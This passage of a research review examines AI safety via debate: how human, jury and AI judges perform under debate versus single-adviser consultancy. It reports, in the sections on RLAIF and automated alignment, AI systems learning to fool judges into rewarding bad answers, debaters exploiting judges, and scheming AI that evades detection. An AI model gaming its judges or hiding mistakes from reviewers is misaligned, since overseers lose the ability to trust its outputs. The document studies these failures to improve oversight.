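After consultancy, the judges would have scored better on this measure by saying "50%" every time. Their score of 0.335 is what someone would get by being 91% confident in every answer but right only 60% of the time. After debate, their score was equivalent to being 85% confident and right 70% of the time, which is still overconfident but much less so.

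The scores before the sessions are harder to interpret because some people seem to have used the confidence scale differently from how it was scored. One judge answered "true" with a confidence of 20. Taken literally, this means an 80% chance that the claim is false, so the judge should have answered "false". The judge probably meant "I'm mostly guessing", which would be closer to 50%. Treating such answers as 20% makes the starting scores look worse whenever the guess was right, so some of debate's improvement may come from fewer people giving low numbers at the end. This cannot easily explain why consultancy made the scores worse, since people who became more confident would have had less reason to give low numbers.

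Misplaced confidence could do a chatbot user more lasting harm than the wrong answer, because a person who is unsure may look for another source. The judge who became 100% confident about air conditioning had no reason to look for one.

### AI judges that imitate people

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would like AI to do some of the judging. The researchers repeated the sessions with AI judges and gave some of them a persona based on a real participant's age, background, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. The table shows how accurate each kind of judge was after a debate.

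| Judge | Right after a debate |
|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o with a persona unknown to the debaters | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o with a persona known to the debaters | 78.5% |

The personas apparently made GPT-4o a better judge, which is surprising because half of the people it imitated held sceptical views. One explanation is that the researchers changed more than the persona. In consultancy, for example, they also told judges with a persona to treat evidence as verified only if it came with a link to a source. The standard instructions did not include this advice, which could improve judgment with or without a persona.

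Giving GPT-4o a persona did not make it judge debates more like the person it was imitating. It reached the same answer as the human judge in 66.1% of debates with a persona and 67.9% without one. Two judges who were right 70% and 77% of the time would agree in about 61% of cases even if their errors were unrelated, so the imitations matched individual people only weakly. In consultancy, however, the persona raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%. These AI judges may be useful for their accuracy, but they are poor evidence of how a sceptical or mainstream person would respond to a debate.

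In the abstract, debate's lead over consultancy is 4% to 10% across claims about COVID-19 and climate change, but according to the paper's appendix, only AI judges rated the climate claims. The evidence on people described here therefore covers only COVID-19, a topic on which many of them had had years to form an opinion.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

The researchers did not randomly assign people to debate or consultancy, which is the main weakness of the comparison. Everyone did the consultancies first. The researchers then invited 51 people back for debates, choosing those who had engaged most thoughtfully and explained their reasoning best. The debates therefore had more careful judges, who had already practised on several claims.

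Selection is unlikely to explain the whole lead. If the 51 had also been right 70% of the time in consultancy, the 17 who were not invited back would have been right only about 30% of the time, assuming they judged an average number of claims. Practice is harder to rule out. By the time of the debates, the judges had seen how persuasively GPT-4o could argue for a false answer, which might have made them more careful in any format. Starting half of them with debates would have shown how much practice contributed.

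The number of sessions also makes the study look larger than it is. Each person judged an average of 6.6 claims in consultancy and 8.8 in debate, so a few unusually gullible or well-informed people could affect many results. The 95% interval for debate's 10.1-point lead would be about 4 to 16 points if all the sessions were independent, but since they aren't, it is probably somewhat wider.

The sceptics' lead of 4.7 points was not statistically significant, and with about 220 sessions in each format, chance could easily produce a difference that large. The researchers also tested whether debate's advantage depended on the judge's beliefs and found no significant effect (p = 0.13). So the study does not establish that mainstream judges benefit more from debate than sceptics do, or that sceptics benefit more from debate than from consultancy.

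Some of the "wrong" answers may not have been mistakes. One debate concerned the claim that men often have more antibodies than women after exposure to the virus, which the study counted as false. The debater arguing for "true" cited a British study in which 43% of male donors had plasma rich enough in antibodies for a trial, compared with 29% of female donors. Its opponent conceded that men may produce more antibodies at first, but argued that women's last longer. The judge switched from "false" to "true", noting that the opponent had changed the subject. This was reasonable given the arguments, but it counted as an error. Ambiguous claims like this one lower the accuracy even an excellent judge could reach.

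### An adviser that is wrong half the time

Assigning the adviser a wrong answer in half of the sessions gives researchers many mistakes to study. As Recchia and colleagues point out, it also means that people who always defer to the adviser will have low accuracy, unlike people who always defer to a chatbot that is usually right. In open consultancy, the AI instead chooses which answer to defend, as a chatbot does when a user asks whether a post is true.

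The rates at which judges followed right and wrong advice give a rough idea of what would happen with a better adviser. The table uses the formula from the first section and assumes that judges start with 61.4% of their answers right and respond to the adviser as they did in the experiment.

| How often the adviser is right | Judges' final accuracy | Accuracy if they always followed the adviser |
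|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 66% | 70% | 66% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 84% | 90% |

A single adviser that was right about two-thirds of the time would make people as accurate as they were after a debate. A more accurate adviser would help them more than the debate did, and if it were right more than 75% of the time, they would do better still by accepting every answer. Debate's advantage in this experiment therefore depends on the single adviser being wrong unusually often, and does not imply that people who want a claim checked should replace a reliable chatbot with two that argue.

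The pessimistic assumption is useful for supervising advanced AI, though, because developers who are trying to find out whether a system is honest cannot assume it is accurate. They need a method that works even with a dishonest adviser. Recchia and colleagues describe experiments by Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI consultants, but those consultants still argued for the wrong answer half the time, so the judges became less accurate as the consultants improved.

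The calculation also assumes that people would treat a mostly reliable adviser the same way, but they might not. With experience, they would probably trust it more and so accept more of its answers, right or wrong. Its remaining errors would also tend to be on harder claims, where people know less and are less able to resist a wrong answer.

Recchia and colleagues tested a more realistic adviser, a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75% of their difficult two-choice questions. They told the 192 participants that the AI was correct most of the time but not always. All of them could question the AI freely, but half first had to read its arguments for both answers. Reading both sides made people more accurate when the AI was wrong, as the COVID-19 results would suggest, but it gave no overall advantage. When an AI is usually right, a good argument against its answer usually supports a mistake,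 so showing both sides helps overall only if it leads people to reject more wrong answers than right ones.

Their participants read the two arguments but no AI rebuttals, so the study does not show whether a full debate would have done better. Rahman and colleagues cannot separate the effect of an opposing case from the effect of rebuttal, because their debates added both.

In another experiment, Recchia and colleagues let people check GPT-4's long answers online and gave half of them the AI's guidance on how to do it. Both groups became more confident in the answers afterwards, even when the answers were wrong. Access to outside sources, which the people judging COVID-19 claims lacked, is therefore not enough to stop people who already expect the AI to be right from trusting its wrong answers.

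## Lay judges and juries in AI debates

Practice may explain part of debate's lead in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, but it played no role in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), where each of the 507 participants had only one session. The study also tested panels of judges, which is relevant to AI developers because they collect ratings from many people and can combine them.

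### Judging claims about unfamiliar science

The researchers chose ten topics in science and technology that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion, images of black holes and mirror life (biological molecules built as mirror images of natural ones). Each person first chose between two general statements about one topic, such as "humans have built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound" and "humans have not built such aircraft". A little under half chose the false one.

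People then answered a more specific question on the same topic with a confidence from 0 to 100. For supersonic flight, the question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which the study counted as true, or only funded exploratory research. Next, they either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three rounds of up to 100 words per turn, or questioned a single copy instructed to defend one of the answers. Finally, they answered the question again. They were not allowed to look anything up.

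Each debater also had to stay consistent with one of the general statements, so the copy defending the false answer about American policy had to argue that nobody had a reliable supersonic airliner. Its opponent could point out that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976.

| What people did | People | Right before | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned one adviser (consultancy) | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
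| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a different question on the topic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with two AIs | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |

The published percentages imply group sizes that add up to 493, slightly fewer than 507. Of the groups that answered the same question twice, only the one in the second row, with 92 people, improved significantly.

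The difference between the formats is clearer in the answers people changed. After a debate, the 92 people corrected 19 of their 54 wrong answers (35%) and gave up 4 of their 38 right ones (11%). After a consultancy, people corrected 16 of 39 wrong answers (41%) and gave up 18 of 41 right ones (44%). They were about as likely to give up a right answer as to correct a wrong one, as one would expect if they followed whatever the adviser argued. Yet their average confidence rose more, from 57 to 73, compared with 58 to 68 after a debate.

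### How solid the gain from debate is

The 16-point gain is probably larger than the debate's true effect, because the debate group started unusually low. People in this group with a false general belief got only 20% of the specific questions right, compared with 33% for such people in the other four groups. If chance caused some of that gap, part of the improvement would have appeared whatever they read. The final score of 57.6% is also not clearly better than guessing, since its 95% interval runs from about 47% to 68%.

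The two groups that read debates before a discussion answered the question again before the discussion began, so their results can be used to check the headline result. Their accuracy rose by 11.0 and 3.8 points. Across all three groups, which included 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of about 10 points (95% interval roughly 5 to 16). Debate therefore helped people, but probably by less than the headline result suggests.

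Carro and colleagues do not report a direct test of debate against consultancy for human judges. By a rough calculation from their figures, the 92 people who read a debate ended 8.9 points more accurate than the 80 who questioned an adviser, but the interval runs from −6 to +24. Debate readers also improved by 18.8 points more, with an interval of about 2 to 36, but that lead depends on their low starting accuracy. The researchers describe assigning people to questions at random but do not say the same of formats, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

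One group answered a different question after reading the debate, to test whether people had learned something general. Someone who read the debate about American policy might, for instance, be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. This group's final score of 58.4% was not significantly above chance. It was close to the 57.6% scored by people who answered the question they had read about, which the researchers take as a sign that the benefit carried over. However, the interval for the difference between the two groups runs from −15 to +13 points, so the benefit could have been much smaller on the new questions. Those questions may also have been easier or harder than the old ones.

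The study's answer key adds some uncertainty. The researchers wrote the statements from reliable sources but did not have experts verify them. For example, they counted as true the general statement that 3D printing had enabled the fabrication of human organs. Someone who thinks only a working, transplantable organ counts could reasonably have chosen the other statement.

People who were more confident after a debate were also more accurate. When the researchers kept only answers with a confidence of at least 75, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 74.0%. A threshold of 85 raised it to 75.0% but left only 27.6% of the answers. Developers could use confidence to discard doubtful ratings, but an AI trained only on confident ratings would be rewarded for making judges confident, and the consultancies show that an AI can do that without making them more accurate.

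### Votes and discussions

Using a jury is an old way to improve on individual judges. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists as an open question whether developers could align AI better by pooling the answers of several raters, by giving more weight to confident ones, or by letting raters talk before they decide. Carro and colleagues tried all three methods.

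The researchers took the votes from answers they had already collected. They sorted 216 people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and counted each person's answer as a vote. In the weighted version, a confident person's vote counted for more.

| Voting rule | Trios right before the debate | Trios right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
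| Majority vote, where most of the trio held the true general belief | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Majority vote, where most of the trio held the false one | 19.4% | 41.7% |

The trios improved by 19 points, nearly twice the gain among individuals, but most of that improvement did not come from voting. Voting magnifies whatever tendency a group already has, so it put the trios about 5 points below the individual judges before the debate and about 4 points above them afterwards. The 4-point lead is a better estimate of what a vote adds to a debate. Weighting votes by confidence added even less, raising the result from 62.5% to 65.3%, a difference of two trios out of 72.

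Discussion did not significantly improve accuracy, but it made people more confident. Groups of two to four people chatted online for three to ten minutes about the debate they had read, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In the other discussion group, each person talked to two AI models that defended opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not significant, and confidence again rose by 5 points. Earlier work by Navajas and colleagues, which AISI cites, found that short discussions in small groups can improve collective accuracy. The result may depend on the kind of question, because a group choosing between two answers cannot settle on a better one in between.

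### Why shared errors are worse than random ones

The last row of the table reflects a basic limit of juries. In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority vote is more likely to be correct as the jury grows, provided that the jurors err independently and each is right more than half the time. If each is right less than half the time, adding jurors makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

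| Number of independent judges | Majority right, if each judge is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The first column of results describes random errors, which judges make through inattention or bad luck. Because different judges make these errors on different questions, a vote removes most of them. The second column describes errors that judges share, such as when a common misconception leads most of them to the same wrong answer. Adding more judges with the same misconception cannot correct these errors.

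The same difference matters when developers train an AI on lay approval. Suppose an AI tries two answers to a question, one true and one false, and is rewarded whenever a judge prefers its answer. If judges are right 60% of the time, the true answer is rewarded more often, and with enough training the AI will learn to give it, though the noise slows the process. If a shared bias makes the judges right only 40% of the time, the false answer is rewarded more often, and further training makes the AI give it more consistently. A developer who looked only at approval ratings would see them rise in both cases.

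An average across many questions can hide this problem. Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest. Overall, one judge would be right 64% of the time and a panel of five 73%, so the panel looks clearly better. But on the difficult fifth, the panel would be right only 32% of the time, and an AI trained on its verdicts would learn the wrong answers more thoroughly than one trained on a single judge's.

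Debate can make a jury more resistant to a shared bias. In the pooled groups, people with the true general belief got 65% of the specific questions right before a debate and 70% afterwards. People with the false belief went from 28% to 44%. A large panel will usually be right if its average member is right more than half the time. With these averages, a panel meets that condition before a debate only if fewer than about 40% of its members hold the false belief. After a debate, the limit rises to about 77%. The exact thresholds are uncertain because they treat all ten topics as alike and rest on a few hundred answers. They still suggest that debate can help a panel reach the right answer when a misconception is common, but not when nearly everybody holds it.

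Judges can make the same errors because they share misconceptions, but also because they all read the same arguments. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), changing the style of one side's arguments shifted the judgments of 369 people by 8.6 percentage points toward that side, whether it was right or wrong.

### AI models as judges

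Carro and colleagues also had eight AI models, all weaker than the debaters on standard tests, judge the same debates.

| Judge | Right before a debate | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
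| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline were statistically significant. Most of the larger models could already answer the questions correctly without a debate, so debates had little room to improve their accuracy, and the experiment is a poor test of how they would judge questions they could not answer alone. The three small models lost accuracy partly because they favoured whichever argument came first. Gemma was right 68% of the time when the case for the true answer came first and 27% of the time when it came second.

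To create judges that were often wrong, the researchers instructed models to adopt a true or a false general belief. The debates moved Claude Sonnet 4 slightly further toward its assigned belief, the opposite of what happened with people. Its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% with a false belief and rose from 91% to 93% with a true one, though neither change was significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief rose from 4% to 20%. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers asked the models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons. A model that kept the false belief may simply have been following the first instruction.

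Panels of AI judges show the limits of a jury whose members are alike. Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were not significantly more accurate than three. When three copies had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%, mainly because panels that began with a correct majority abandoned the right answer or failed to agree. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven drawn from different models. These panels also had varied personas, so the experiment cannot show whether the mix of models or the mix of personas helped.

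Developers already use AI judges to reward other AI systems during training, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that the system being trained learns to fool the judge into rewarding bad answers, and that adding an opposing debater reduces this. Debate may protect an AI judge from exploitation even where it does not make the judge more accurate on a fixed set of questions. The protection is incomplete. Carro and colleagues cite work by Wells and colleagues in which debate training improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

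### A debate that allows for human error

Geoffrey Irving, who led the 2018 paper that proposed debate as a safety method, argued in 2025 that systematic human error is a weak point of the method and considered how to design around it. He treats a debate as a substitute for a much longer inquiry, in which people would split a hard question into a huge number of small ones, answer them all and combine the answers. That would take far too long, so two AIs argue about which small question decides the matter, and people answer only that one.

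This scheme can handle random mistakes by putting the same question to several people. If a mistake is systematic, asking again produces the same wrong answer, so the inquiry has to reach its conclusion through different questions that people get right. Since nobody knows which answers are wrong, Irving proposes assuming only that people are wrong on at most a small share ε (epsilon) of questions.

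He then changes the rules of the debate to fit that assumption:

1. One AI, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and another, Bob, argues that it is not.
2. Bob chooses a rule that picks out certain questions. The rule may cover no more than the share ε of all questions.
3. Whenever the debate reaches a question covered by the rule, Bob can replace the human answer with any answer he likes.
4. Alice wins only if her case survives.

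If Alice's argument that a bridge is safe depends on one human judgment about its cables, Bob can overrule that judgment and win. But if three unrelated lines of evidence each show that the bridge is safe, he has to overrule all three, which may exceed the number he is allowed. In theory, with debaters of unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her claim would hold up even if people were wrong on any fraction ε of the questions.

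Freezing a copy of Bob at the start of the debate could keep him from changing his rule partway through. The copy would decide for each question whether to overrule the human answer, and testing it on a sample of questions would check that it did not do so too often. But the copy would need to have worked out in advance where people might be wrong.

The protection can also make true claims fail. When all the evidence for a claim lies in a narrow specialty, the relevant questions may make up less than ε of the total, in which case Bob can overrule all of them.

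A more serious difficulty is deciding which questions the human error rate, ε, refers to. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they meet in ordinary life, but debaters choose the questions they put to a judge, and a debater trained to win could steer every debate into that 1%. The error rate would then be 1% on everyday questions and 100% on the questions judges face. Developers can see which questions trained debaters raise, so they could measure errors on those instead, but they would still have to assume that the errors are few.

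Measuring errors requires a better source of answers than the judges. One option is to give teams of experts plenty of time to answer a sample of the questions. Another is to raise ε until the debaters can no longer establish anything useful and then lower it a little, but that bases the safety margin on what is practical rather than on how often people are wrong.

Carro and colleagues' experiment provides little evidence about this danger, as they acknowledge. Their debaters argued for assigned answers to fixed questions and could not seek out the questions that people find most misleading. The 58.6% accuracy is therefore an estimate for questions that nobody selected for being misleading.

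### How much weight lay judgment can bear

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, the most developed case for debate, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline how a company might argue that an AI research assistant trained through debate is safe. They assume that human judges reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach them, which developers still have to establish. They limit the argument to a setting where a few mistakes do little damage. The AI works in an isolated data centre, and developers continue to train it while it is in use. They also exclude questions that involve value judgments and choose a domain in which they expect people to have less systematic bias. Even with these limits, they do not think a developer could make a strong argument of this kind today.

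Buhl and colleagues report that in earlier experiments, debate improved accuracy when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, such as the text of a story. This benefit had not carried over to settings where both had the same information. Carro and colleagues' human judges fall between these two cases, because no text was hidden from them but Claude Opus 4.5 knew far more about the topics than they did. Recchia and colleagues add that ideal judges would have no prior opinion and would not know which answer the AI favours. Carro and colleagues' result is encouraging in this respect, because debate helped people who started with the wrong opinion.

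*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) makes the strongest case against relying on lay judges. Three of its four authors also wrote the sketch in favour of debate. The paper examines a plan to let AI agents do much of the research needed to make later AI systems safe. Many of the tasks have no clear test of success, and people make systematic errors in judging the results, so their approval does not show that the work is correct.

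Training an AI on reviewers' approval can make its mistakes harder for them to catch. Suppose an AI makes 80 obvious mistakes, of which reviewers catch nine in ten, and 20 subtle ones, of which they catch one in ten. Reviewers catch 74 of the 100. If training then removes the obvious mistakes, which reviewers usually punish, reviewers will catch only a tenth of those that remain. The work will look far better, but the earlier 74% catch rate will be no guide to how much reviewers now miss. Laboratory tests of lay judges have the same limitation, because they measure how people respond to an AI that has not been trained on their approval.

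Bowkis and colleagues also argue that debate has no good way of combining evidence that shares a weakness. Their example is a set of ten research papers that each suggest a new AI is not scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goal. If all ten depend on the same mistaken theory of how AI systems behave, they may all be wrong together. Suppose each paper would miss a scheming AI 20% of the time. If the errors were independent, all ten would miss it about once in ten million cases. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong and makes all of them miss it, the risk that all ten miss it is at least one in ten. This is the same problem that arises with juries, and a human judge who checks each paper separately will not find the flaw.

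Replacing people altogether would not remove the difficulty. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, points out that developers depend on human judgment at every stage, from choosing training data to auditing finished systems. It names biased judgment and the inability to verify expert work among five bottlenecks in human supervision. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* had already called for experiments on the human side of the problem in 2019.

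Defenders and doubters could both accept that lay people who read a debate between AIs correct more mistakes than they introduce, at least on factual questions with known answers and against debaters that have not learned to exploit them. In the pooled data, they corrected 35% of their wrong answers and gave up 16% of their right ones. Their verdicts are therefore usable for training AI where single mistakes do little harm and developers regularly check a sample against experts' verdicts. Both sides could also accept that the verdicts are too unreliable to certify that a powerful AI is safe. After reading a debate, people were still wrong about four times in ten, and most of those who began with a false belief about the topic still chose the wrong answer.

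They would disagree about whether better methods can close that gap. A more informative experiment would train debaters for a long time to win over lay judges and let the debaters choose which questions to contest. Experts would then check how often the judges were wrong on those questions, and whether different judges made the same errors.
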